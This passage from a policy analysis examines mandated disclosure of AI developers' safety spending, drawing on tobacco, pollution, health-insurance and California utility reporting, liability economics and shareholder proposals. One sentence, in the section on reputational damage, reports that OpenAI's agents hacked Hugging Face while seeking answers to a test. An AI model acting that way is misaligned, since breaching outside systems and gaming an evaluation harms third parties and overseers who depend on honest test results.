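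EFRAG found the benefits to readers hard to quantify and mostly described them in words. This makes the costs look larger by comparison, but it doesn't show that the benefits are small. The €11 billion covers reporting on everything from greenhouse gas emissions to anti-corruption policies, and a requirement to publish one spending figure would cost a small fraction of that. Some of the expense comes from the materiality assessment. A rule that required companies to report safety spending would spare them from assessing whether to report it, though they would still have to calculate the amount.

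### Do AI harms fit the social topics?

Many of the harms that AI causes its users fall under the consumer standard, which covers privacy, health and safety, the protection of children, and discrimination. A developer whose chatbot encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves could report this as an impact on consumers. It would then have to describe its response and, if the sums were significant, state how much it had spent. The standard also calls for an explanation of how the company handles tension between protecting consumers and pressures such as sales.

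The same standard excludes consumers' misuse or unlawful use of a product. This is a serious limitation for AI, because some of the gravest dangers involve a user asking a model for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Most of the victims would never have used the product, so they would not be its consumers either.

They might count as an affected community under EFRAG's *ESRS S3* (2026). People who live beside a data centre and lose sleep because of noise from its cooling fans clearly could. EFRAG's *Affected community* (2026) defines the term as people "living or working in the same area" whom the company's operations or value chain may affect, including communities at a distance. A city whose hospitals lost power after an AI-assisted attack might fit that definition. The world's population probably would not, because the definition refers to people in "the same area".

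Under the general requirements, a company must also report, in its own terms, any material impact that no topical standard covers well enough, and the request for actions and spending applies to these impacts too. Impacts include those connected with a company's products, and only the consumer standard excludes misuse. A developer could therefore treat catastrophic misuse as a material impact. It could hardly dismiss the danger merely by calling it unlikely, since severity takes precedence over likelihood for threats to human rights, including the right to life.

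But the developer itself would have to recognise the impact and define the spending. Under the standards, it should consider comparability with others in its sector, but the standards don't give the sector a common definition. One developer might count only its work to stop its models from helping with weapons, and report €80 million. A rival doing much the same work might also count the cost of protecting its models from theft, and report €300 million.

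## How do agencies obtain spending figures for safety or public accountability?

The European standards let each company define its own safety spending, but an agency can set the definition itself. US cigarette companies break down their marketing budgets into categories chosen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Health insurers sort their costs into categories defined by federal regulators, and California's gas and electric companies compare what they spent on safety with what the state let them collect for it. None of these companies may omit a figure solely because it is immaterial to investors.

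### From statute to published figure

An agency usually collects spending figures under a statute that names a public purpose and gives it the power to demand information. The agency defines the cost categories, decides which companies must report, and sends them all the same form. A federal agency generally also needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more companies the same questions, and it must renew that approval at least every three years. After the companies respond, the agency can publish each company's figures, publish only an industry total, or keep everything for its own staff.

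If an agency asks every large chemical company what it spent on preventing leaks, even the largest must answer, although its lawyers could reasonably call the amount immaterial in an SEC filing. If a company doesn't answer, the agency knows that the figure is missing and can demand it. GAO's investigators, by contrast, could not be sure that companies had left out pollution figures they were required to report.

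The consequences of reporting a high or low spending figure depend on the agency's other powers. The FTC's cigarette orders and the Census Bureau's pollution survey collect information without penalizing companies for high or low figures. Health regulators make insurers pay rebates if they spend too little on care, and California's regulators can consider a utility's past spending when deciding how much it may charge next.

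### Cigarette marketing

The FTC has reported on cigarette sales, advertising and promotion since 1967, according to its *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023). It gets the data under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it order a company to answer written questions about its business without first accusing the company of breaking the law. The FTC addresses the orders to the ultimate parent companies of the largest manufacturers, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to leave spending out by moving it to a subsidiary.

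Under the orders, companies report their sales and the amount they spent in each listed category, such as coupons, magazine advertisements and payments to shops. In 2022 the companies spent $5.74 billion on price discounts for cigarette retailers, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This was 71.7 percent of their spending, which implies a total of about $8 billion. The total alone would not show that most of the money went to making cigarettes cheaper. The CDC warns that discounts could increase smoking among price-sensitive people, including the young. A legislature that wanted to reduce youth smoking would learn from the breakdown to look at discounts before advertisements.

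Researchers have used spending data to answer questions about the tobacco industry that companies' public statements about their plans could not settle. In February 2026, Levy, Travis and Cummings examined marketing expenditures to see whether cigarette companies were moving away from cigarettes as they expanded into other nicotine products. They concluded that the companies were adding ways to become addicted to nicotine, according to Generation Without Tobacco's *United States* (2026).

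The FTC has an easier job than an agency measuring safety spending would have, because a discount paid to a shop is recorded on an invoice and nobody has to judge why the company paid it. One item in the orders does depend on purpose, which is spending on advertising meant to discourage young people from using tobacco. Such advertising may also improve the company's reputation, and the FTC can't tell from the invoice which aim mattered more.

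The FTC relies on the companies' own answers, though it can go to court to enforce an order, and knowingly giving a false answer is a crime. It combines the manufacturers' figures before publishing them, partly because the law restricts its disclosure of confidential business information. Readers can therefore follow the industry over half a century but can't use the report to compare individual manufacturers' marketing.

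Coverage also depends on which companies the FTC questions and what it asks them. Makers of cigars and hookah tobacco do not have to report their marketing spending, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The FTC had asked smokeless tobacco companies about their sales of nicotine pouches and similar products without tobacco, but not about their spending on promotion for these products. Sales rose from $452.8 million in 2020 to $1.06 billion in 2022, according to the FTC. *FTC Cigarette and Smokeless Tobacco Data Collection* records that the agency sought approval in 2024 to ask about promotion as well, because sales had more than doubled and the products seemed especially popular with young people.

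The FTC doesn't need a new law to add that question or to stop asking for spending figures. Its current approval for the tobacco orders runs to September 2027, and a commission with other priorities could let it lapse.

### The pollution survey

The Census Bureau collected figures much closer to safety spending. Every year from 1973 to 1994, except 1987, it surveyed manufacturers on what they spent to reduce pollution, according to EPA's *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*. The survey covered equipment and operating costs for both voluntary and legally required work, so it included the wages and voluntary projects that the SEC's pollution item leaves out.

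The Census Bureau dropped the survey after 1994 to save money. At the same time, the Bureau of Economic Analysis ended its own annual analysis, which it had used to estimate that the whole country spent $122 billion on pollution control in 1994. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection* (1997) describes the two series as the consistent, basic sources on pollution control costs. The agencies ended them even though both supporters and critics of environmental regulation had reason to want the numbers.

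The EPA paid for a new survey of spending in 1999. In *A Change of PACE*, Becker and Shadbegian (2004) compared its form with the 1994 form and found it substantially different, so researchers could not simply extend the old series. A fall in reported spending between the two years might mean that companies had spent less, or only that the government had asked different questions.

*Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing* (Becker and Shadbegian, 2007) describes a more careful redesign of the survey, which the EPA began in late 2003. The survey had run for more than 20 years without a thorough evaluation. Researchers interviewed people at plants and trade associations and drafted a new form with a panel of economists, an environmental engineer and a specialist in survey design. They tried the form at 18 plants and compared the answers with independent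 cost estimates. The Census Bureau then tested it on 2,000 plants before sending the final version to about 20,000.

This is a good model for defining safety spending. The trial with 18 plants was especially useful because it could reveal when a plant's accountants and an outside engineer counted different things. The form also separated four activities: preventing pollution, treating or capturing it, recycling, and disposal. An agency could similarly separate the cost of making a product less dangerous from the cost of guarding it or dealing with accidents.

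The survey found that manufacturers spent $20.7 billion on operating costs and $5.9 billion on equipment in 2005. A rule like the SEC's, which covers only capital spending, would have missed more than three-quarters of this spending. The redesigned survey was similar enough to the 1994 version for the EPA to compare the two. Adjusted for inflation, operating costs had fallen about 16 percent since 1994 and capital spending about 41 percent. The totals alone can't show whether companies had become careless, found cheaper equipment or closed dirty factories.

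The Census Bureau publishes only totals, and researchers have to apply for access to individual plants' answers. A family living beside a refinery could therefore learn what the petroleum industry spent but not what that refinery spent. SEC filings name the companies but give no figure for most of them. Confidentiality may have made the census answers more honest, because the law keeps them from the officials who enforce pollution limits, so a plant manager would have had less reason to exaggerate.

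The EPA and the Census Bureau took more than four years to redesign the survey, run it and publish the results in April 2008. The EPA had said that a further survey would depend on resources. The Census Bureau still lists 2005 as the last year covered, so the government has only once used the much better form it paid for.

### A minimum share for medical care

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gives insurers a direct financial reason to report more spending. For plans sold to individuals and small employers, it requires an insurer to spend at least 80 percent of its premiums on medical care and quality improvement. For large employers the minimum is 85 percent. The share is the medical loss ratio:

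(medical claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and fees)

Suppose an insurer that sells to individuals collects $100 million in premiums and pays $5 million in taxes and fees. It spends $70 million on claims and $2 million on quality improvement. Its ratio is 72 ÷ 95, or 75.8 percent. It needed to spend $76 million to reach 80 percent, so it owes its customers the $4 million difference in rebates. The real calculation averages three years and makes allowances for small insurers, but otherwise works the same way.

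If the insurer can describe $4 million of its administrative costs as quality improvement, its ratio rises to exactly 80 percent and it owes nothing, even though no patient gets better care. The category has caused disputes for this reason. A programme to keep patients from returning to hospital counts, but one designed mainly to control costs does not, though the same nurse might work on both. In 2022 federal regulators specified that only spending directly related to better care counts, because some insurers had included part of their overheads, such as office space and marketing.

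The insurance regime does well on several of the tests that the pollution survey and the cigarette reports fail. The law sets the denominator, the federal health department posts individual insurers' filings, and regulators can examine the records behind them. But insurers have money at stake in how they classify their spending, so regulators have to keep defending the definition. An agency that collected figures only for information would face less of this pressure, though a company might still want to look generous.

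The best-known study of the rule's effects, *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019), found that insurers could also satisfy it through higher medical claims. The study used the rule's introduction as a natural experiment, comparing how costs changed at insurers that had been different distances below the minimum. Claims rose nearly one-for-one with that distance, increasing by 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market. An earlier version, *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2017), also found that premiums did not change.

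The law limits an insurer's profit as a share of premiums but not in dollars. Ignoring taxes and spending on quality improvement, an insurer with $80 million of claims can collect $100 million in premiums and keep $20 million for administration and profit. If claims rise to $100 million, it can collect $125 million and keep $25 million. An insurer near this limit therefore has less reason to bargain hard with hospitals. Even if it can't raise premiums, as the 2017 result suggests, letting claims rise costs it no more than paying the same amount in rebates.

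Patients may have gained by receiving more care for the same premium, or insurers may have paid more for the same care. The average ratio in the individual market rose from 84.1 percent in 2011 to 92.9 percent in 2016, but the economist Xiaoxi Zhao thinks it is far from obvious that higher ratios mean better or more affordable insurance. The government also overhauled that market in 2014, so the minimum can't explain the whole rise.

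These results show the risk of spending targets more than the risk of disclosure. An insurer that only had to publish its ratio would have owed no rebate, so it would have had much less reason to let its costs rise. But a published figure can become a target. If newspapers ranked companies by their reported safety budgets, managers might start treating the industry average as a minimum.

### California after San Bruno

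In September 2010 a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's prices and safety, hired Overland Consulting to examine its spending. Overland found that PG&E had diverted tens of millions of dollars from maintaining its large transmission pipes, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*. A later audit by the same firm also criticised spending on the smaller distribution lines. Overland could not say exactly where the money had gone, Claims Journal (2013) reported, and PG&E disputed some of the findings.

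The consulting firm Brattle reached the opposite conclusion about the transmission business. Its *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* compared 12 years of PG&E's spending with the amounts built into the company's approved revenue, and found that PG&E had spent at least as much as the state had authorised. Brattle blamed the disagreement on differences in method and flaws in the audit. Experts could not settle whether PG&E had underspent on the pipelines, even after a fatal explosion, because they had no agreed benchmark.

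Every few years, each large utility in California asks the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) how much it may collect from customers, and supports its request with forecasts for particular programmes. The CPUC's *Decision Incorporating a Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework into the Rate Case Plan* (2014) required the utilities to file an annual Risk Spending Accountability Report that compares authorised and actual spending and explains significant differences. A separate law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 591*, requires a utility to tell the CPUC each year if it has redirected money authorised for maintenance, safety or reliability.

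The authorised amount is a forecast, so a utility may spend more or less if conditions change. The CPUC's *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016), its staff's first report of this kind, explains how a utility's profit incentives can also affect its spending. Customers pay the full amount authorised for running costs, such as inspections, so a utility can increase its short-term profit by doing fewer inspections. It earns a return on equipment over many years, so spending more on equipment can increase its long-term profit. A utility might therefore prefer a new pipeline to a cheaper programme of inspections that made people just as safe.

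That first report also showed that a single total is not enough, because it can hide large shortfalls in particular kinds of work. In 2014 and 2015 combined, PG&E spent $7.99 billion of the $8.06 billion authorised for safety-related work on its gas and electric systems, a shortfall of 1 percent. Yet it spent 38 percent less than authorised on replacing gas pipelines in 2014. In both years, it also spent less than half the authorised amount on mapping its gas network, which the CPUC had named as a priority. PG&E explained that it had moved money from replacing gas mains to replacing the smaller pipes that lead to customers' buildings, and spending on those had in fact risen.

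The CPUC later improved the form through its *Phase Two Decision Adopting Risk Spending Accountability Report Requirements* (2019), which added work units such as miles of line or numbers of poles, where a programme has them. Utilities must explain a difference in running costs above $10 million, or above $5 million if it is also at least 20 percent. The limits for equipment are twice as high. These limits are mostly fixed sums, as Georgiev wanted for the largest companies, and they determine only whether a utility has to explain a figure, not whether it has to report it.

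Reporting units of work alongside dollars helps because a report that gives only dollars can make higher costs look like more safety work. The CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025) examines a programme to replace worn overhead equipment, including crossarms and leaking transformers. PG&E spent $252.2 million on it, 74 percent more than the $144.9 million authorised, but each unit of work cost $14,149 instead of $7,415. Those figures imply that PG&E completed about 17,800 units, compared with about 19,500 in the authorised plan.

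PG&E spent $15.8 billion across all its activities in 2024, compared with $13.7 billion authorised. The total includes items such as human resources and computer systems, so it is not a safety budget. Running costs for gas distribution and for gas transmission and storage were each more than a quarter below the authorised amount, while spending on equipment for the electric network was 35 percent above the authorised amount.

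The state's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, argued that some of the extra spending was a sign of neglect. By its count, PG&E had underspent by $101 million on planned replacement of overhead wires between 2020 and 2024. In 2024 alone, PG&E spent about $220 million more than authorised on emergency replacements, which include failed wires. An independent safety monitor found that PG&E was replacing only about half the miles of wire needed each year. Some emergencies would have happened anyway, but the office could use the reported sums to make a specific case to the regulator.

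The most recent large example comes from Southern California Edison's *Risk Spending Accountability Report for 2025* (2026). The company spent $5.01 billion on equipment for safety, reliability and maintenance, 16 percent less than the $5.95 billion authorised. Running costs for such work came to $1.78 billion, 3 percent below. It also breaks down part of the spending by the risk it is meant to reduce:

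| Risk and type of cost | Authorised, 2025 | Spent, 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire, equipment | $1,253.9 million | $998.3 million | −20% |
| Underground equipment failure, equipment | $202.4 million | $72.0 million | −64% |
| Hydroelectric asset failure, equipment | $5.2 million | $33.7 million | +555% |
| Cyberattack, running costs | $41.8 million | $32.4 million | −23% |
| Employee safety, running costs | $81.1 million | $69.7 million | −14% |
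| Contractor safety, running costs | $0.5 million | $0.1 million | −78% |

The shortfall in wildfire spending looks alarming because power lines have started deadly fires in California. Edison says that storms early in the year diverted repair crews, and that it held back on replacing distribution equipment because the CPUC did not approve its budget until September 2025. That budget relied on forecasts from 2022. Running costs were also lower partly because inspectors found fewer dead and dying trees to remove. A shortfall can result from efficiency, delay or neglect, and readers have only the utility's explanation to tell them which it was.

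A change in accounting can make spending figures misleading to compare, as with the contractor safety figure. Edison records much of this cost as general overhead, and in 2025 it moved more of it there, so the authorised and spent amounts in the table are both too low. Someone who read only the table would think the company had spent about $111,000 protecting its contractors. Edison discloses this in a footnote, and there is no sign that it meant to hide anything.

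### Review without an audit

The CPUC posts many of the utilities' reports and its staff's replies in its *Risk Spending Accountability Reports* collection. When staff reviewed PG&E's 2024 report, they found errors in several tables, which the company corrected after they asked for more data. They also found that PG&E had given some required explanations only for programmes with large differences, although the rules required them for every programme. Their letter recommended that the company do better next year.

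None of this is an audit. In 2014 the CPUC's policy staff proposed one, warning the CPUC not to accept the utilities' statements without checking them. The CPUC told its staff to review and verify the reports instead, because the word "audit" might imply that they had to follow formal accounting standards. Ava Community Energy, a public electricity supplier in PG&E's territory, complains in *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) that the CPUC still does not regularly check whether utilities spent money as authorised, so customers could pay for the same work more than once.

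Underspending also carries no automatic penalty, though participants in the next rate case can use the reports to question a company's new request. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is stricter about the money reactor owners set aside to dismantle their plants. Owners must report the amount at least every two years against a required minimum, and they generally have to make up any shortfall.

California has found it much harder to report what its safety spending achieves. The 2014 decision also ordered a companion report comparing expected and actual reductions in risk. Ten years later, CPUC staff wrote in *Risk Mitigation Accountability Reports (RMAR)* (2024) that such a report had "proven elusive". San Diego Gas & Electric had filed an interim version, but staff judged it to be mostly another comparison of spending.

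The utilities have a serious objection to the companion report. San Diego Gas & Electric and its sister company, Southern California Gas, argue that nobody can know the actual reduction in risk with certainty, so the report would compare one estimate with another. Edison points out that dams fail so rarely that its tables would be full of zeros. A year without a dam failure is little evidence that the company has made one less likely.

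CPUC (2025) adopted guidelines for the companion report anyway. Utilities will have to estimate the benefit of the work they completed, report what they spent on it, and explain why they think it reduced the risk. For rare disasters, they can describe what they learned even if none occurred. The CPUC left the date of the first report, and what to do about a utility that falls short, to later workshops.

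## Do investors' interests cover harm to third parties?

California spent years building its reporting system, and people still disagree about what it should measure. AI would hardly need a similar system if investors already had good reason to ask what developers spend on protecting other people. Investors have some reason to ask, because a company that harms third parties can have to pay for it. But the company pays for a smaller share of the harm as the harm grows, so investors' interests cover the smallest share in the accidents that would hurt the most people.

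### How harm returns to the company

A company that injures third parties may face lawsuits and stricter regulation, lose customers, or gain a bad reputation that makes it harder to hire staff and raise money. All of these reduce profits, so a reasonable investor would want to know whether the company spends enough on preventing accidents. Securities law could then require the company to disclose its safety spending without a separate public-interest justification.

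Shareholders and analysts already argue that harm to third parties can become a cost to investors. The sponsors of a proposal at Alphabet, Google's parent, wrote that better governance of AI would make harm less likely and reduce "eventual remedy costs", according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst describes failures by AI agents as an investment risk that could lead to legal liability and tighter regulation.

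Liability is the strongest of these links when a court can identify the victims and the cause. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, using some of its own resources, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to pay claims. Shareholders in both companies had an interest in avoiding more such lawsuits.

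The link is weaker when someone other than the developer directly causes the harm. If a criminal uses an AI model to plan an attack on a hospital, patients who sue the developer would have to show that it owed them a duty of care and that the attack depended on the model's help. Some victims would also lack the money to sue, or live in countries whose courts have no power over the developer. The developer might then pay for only a small fraction of the harm, even if it could afford to pay for all of it.

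New regulation usually follows an accident and applies to the whole industry, so a careless developer shares the cost with its careful rivals. Regulation can even benefit shareholders in the largest companies by keeping competitors out. In the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), Gil Luria, head of technology research at D.A. Davidson, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted regulation partly for this reason.

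Customers can quickly punish a company whose product harms them. Anthropic told investors that many of its customers can stop spending at any time, and that its five largest provide about a quarter of its revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. A model that corrupted those customers' data could therefore cost Anthropic a lot of money. But the same customers may lose nothing when a model harms a third party, and they may prefer weaker safeguards if that makes the product faster.

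Damage to a company's reputation is harder to measure, but one recent case suggests that it can be mild. The Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models, while looking for answers to a test. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites one of Reuters' sources as saying that in October OpenAI was telling investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched a new model, and that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. Growth might have been even faster without the incident, and the harm was far smaller than a catastrophe would cause.

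Investors may also want to know about safety spending without wanting more of it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown. The Los Angeles Times reported that on the next trading day Nvidia's shares fell 3 percent, AMD's 4 percent and Intel's 6 percent. This is only indirect evidence of how investors view safety spending, because chipmakers have more to lose from a slowdown than from a developer hiring more safety staff. Still, some investors seem to have expected greater caution to reduce profits, and they might buy a developer's shares if they learned that it had halved its safety budget.

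### When the harm exceeds the company's value

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Liability can correct it by making the company pay. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it does will buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But limited liability means that shareholders can't lose more than they have invested, so if the harm exceeds what the company can pay, the victims can't collect the rest from them.

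Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 million fire. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm's expected loss is only $100,000 because it can lose no more than its assets. It would not spend $300,000 a year on a sprinkler system that removed the danger, although the system would save more than three times its cost.

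Shavell found that firms unable to pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to buy insurance and too much reason to engage in dangerous activities. The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes the care the law requires owes nothing. Even a firm that couldn't pay in full may then find it cheaper to be careful. But a court has to decide what proper care would have been, which is difficult when the technology is new and experts disagree about it.

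A very large company can have the same problem if the harm it could cause exceeds its value. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs society $5 trillion. The expected social loss is $5 billion a year. Shareholders can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $1.5 billion a year. If liability would wipe them out in only one in three such disasters, and they would lose nothing in the others, their expected loss is $0.5 billion a year.

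| | Expected loss a year | Share of the company's value | Gain from halving the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $5 billion | 0.33% | $2.5 billion a year |
| Shareholders who always lose everything | $1.5 billion | 0.10% | $0.75 billion a year |
| Shareholders who lose everything one time in three | $0.5 billion | 0.03% | $0.25 billion a year |

Now suppose the developer could halve the chance of disaster by spending $1 billion a year. The expected benefit to society would be $2.5 billion a year. Shareholders would lose money even if a disaster would make their shares worthless, because they would pay $1 billion a year to avoid an expected loss of $0.75 billion. Someone with $10,000 of shares faces an expected loss from the disaster of at most $10 a year, much less than the value of those shares might change on an ordinary day.

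Some investors would still want to know about a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything, and under *Basic*, materiality depends on magnitude as well as probability. But shareholders can lose at most $1.5 trillion, however much more the disaster costs society.

The gap also depends on the company's size. The same danger would cost shareholders of a $20 billion developer at most $20 million a year in expectation. Shareholders of the larger developer have nearly the full financial incentive to prevent a $20 billion accident, as long as the victims can prove their claims. Investor disclosure is therefore much better suited to serious accidents that a company can pay for than to catastrophes.

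The example's $1.5 trillion is close to a real figure. At its offer price in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only outstanding shares and about $1.5 trillion counting all potential shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Victims could collect far less, since a disaster would probably destroy most of the shares' value. They would have a claim on the company's assets, which included $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but suppliers might also have claims because Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases.

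Insurance can narrow the gap by paying victims when the company can't and by charging careless companies more, so that shareholders pay something for the danger every year. But Anthropic has told investors in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

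Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, and this warning gives no probability or amount. But it is consistent with what insurers are doing. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The article adds that most AI accidents would not be catastrophic, and that existing policies may cover some of them.

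Anthropic wrote the warning in its prospectus for investors, so it concerns losses that the company might have to bear without insurance. Victims would bear any harm beyond what the company and its insurers could pay for. Investors can learn the limit of their protection from the prospectus, but it gives no figure for safety spending and offers outsiders little help in judging how well they are protected.

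### Shareholders who own everything else

The calculation is different for large pension and index funds, which hold a small part of nearly every listed company. If an AI disaster shut down banks and power grids, those funds would lose money on the banks and utilities as well as on the developer. They could therefore bear part of the harm from which limited liability protects the developer's other shareholders.

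Three law professors have developed this argument. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), Madison Condon applied it to climate change. A fund that owns both oil companies and many businesses that a warmer climate would damage may gain by pressing the oil companies to cut emissions, even if the oil companies' shares fall. Jeffrey Gordon argued in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022) that diversified funds should concentrate on dangers to the whole market, because they already spread the risk of any one company failing. John Coffee's *The Future of Disclosure* (2021) argues that diversified investors need information about these market-wide risks, even though an investor in one company might not want it.

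Their argument can reverse the answer in the $5 trillion example. Suppose half of the loss would fall on other listed companies, and a fund owns a tenth of the developer and a tenth of each of those companies. The fund's share of the $1 billion safety programme is $100 million a year. The programme halves the chance of disaster, which reduces the expected loss on the fund's other holdings by $125 million a year. The fund should support the programme even if the developer would never pay damages.

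The fund wants the safety figure in order to protect its financial returns, the interest that Atkins says disclosure should serve. So the SEC could perhaps avoid claiming a power to act for the public and still require a figure that also helps the public.

Some large owners vote for more oversight of AI. In 2026 Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, backed a proposal for Alphabet to report on how its products might aid government surveillance and censorship, according to Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026). But the fund also has ethical commitments, so the vote doesn't show that it was trying to protect its shares in other companies.

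### What a portfolio leaves out

Many losses would not affect a diversified fund. If a disaster killed 100,000 people, their families would lose far more than listed companies would lose in workers and customers. Damage to children, subsistence farmers and public hospitals might barely affect share prices. If only $1 trillion of the $5 trillion loss fell on other listed companies, the safety programme would save the fund $50 million a year on those holdings. It would save another $25 million on the fund's shares in the developer if the developer were held liable one time in three. The programme would still cost the fund $100 million, so the fund would be better off without it, although society would gain as much from it as before.

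Some of a developer's main owners also have portfolios tied more closely to AI. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought shares in a $26 billion private placement, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). These companies make chips or sell computing power, so a safety measure that slowed AI could reduce both their sales and the value of these shares.

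Fund managers also have little reason to act on their clients' behalf. In the more favourable version of the example, the fund gains $25 million a year after paying its share of the safety programme. A manager who charges 0.05 percent of assets would earn $12,500 from that gain, too little to pay an expert to study developers' safety budgets. Rival funds with the same shares would get the same benefit free. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in 2019 that incentives like these lead index funds to spend too little on overseeing companies and to defer too readily to the companies' managers. Publishing safety spending would make oversight cheaper, but a fund would still have to use the figure.

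At some companies, even determined funds couldn't outvote the founders. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10 percent of the company but control 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters through a single special share. An independent trust elects a majority of the board, according to the International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Public shareholders who thought Anthropic was spending too little on safety could still complain or sell their shares.

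Founder control might instead lead to more safety spending than other shareholders would choose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' returns. The commentator thezvi is less reassured in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, because the company seems to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Either way, the decision depends mainly on the founders' judgement, and most of their wealth is presumably in one company.

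The law also makes it difficult to justify disclosure by its importance to a shareholder's other investments. James McRitchie, a diversified shareholder in Meta, sued its directors for maximising the company's own value at the expense of diversified shareholders' wider portfolios. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. The case concerned how directors run a company rather than what they must disclose, but federal courts likewise judge whether an event is material by its importance to the company concerned. A future SEC could write a rule for diversified owners, as Coffee's argument suggests, though it would have to defend a new idea of who the reasonable investor is.

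### Asking through a shareholder proposal

Shareholders can also ask a company for information that no rule requires it to disclose. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held at least $2,000 of shares for three years can have a proposal included in the documents the company sends out before its annual meeting, where shareholders vote on it. The vote is usually advisory, but strong support can persuade managers to act.

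Investors have used the rule to raise many concerns about AI. The votes below come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), Sustainable Investor's *AI proposals ask tech giants to go beyond platitudes*, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

| Company and year | What the sponsors wanted | Support |
|---|---|---|
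| Microsoft, 2023 | A report on risks from generative AI | 21% |
| Apple, 2024 | A report on its use of AI | 37.5% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | An assessment of its checks on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Over 26% |
| Amazon, 2026 | A report on whether AI and data centres threaten its emissions targets | 18.4% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | An assessment of risks from misusing outside data in AI | 12.3% |
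| Meta, 2026 | The same assessment | 10.2% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | 3.7% |

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. Part of the fall may be due to changes in what the proposals asked for, since shareholders tend to resist detailed instructions to the board. The results at Alphabet and Meta also understate support among other shareholders, because founders control 52.9 percent of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8 percent at Meta. If the founders all voted against the data proposal, about 26 percent of the other votes at each company supported it. The same adjustment raises support for Alphabet's audit-committee proposal only to about 8 percent.

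The Canadian company Shopify shows a similar gap. Shareholders cast 86.14 percent of votes against a responsible AI policy in June 2026, but the group behind the proposal estimated that 26.7 percent of independent shareholders had supported it, according to BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026). Founder control explains some of the low support, but most outside shareholders also opposed the proposals.

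None of the sponsors in the table wanted a safety-spending figure, but some investors are seeking other figures about AI. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle that would have each company report its return on AI investment. The group, which works with union pension funds, notes in the Amazon proposal that the company's capital spending has grown from $4.6 billion in 2015 to around $220 billion in 2026, and asks Amazon to disclose how much revenue it needs to match its past returns (SOC Investment Group, 2026). Safety spending would matter to that calculation mainly as a cost.

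Sponsors who care about the public also have to present their concern as a risk to shareholders, like the trust that questioned drug prices in Lipton's example. Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026) describes a proposal at Alphabet that cites research finding false claims in nearly 17 percent of Google's AI search overviews. People who believe those claims bear much of the harm, yet the group's headline calls for an assessment of "material risks".

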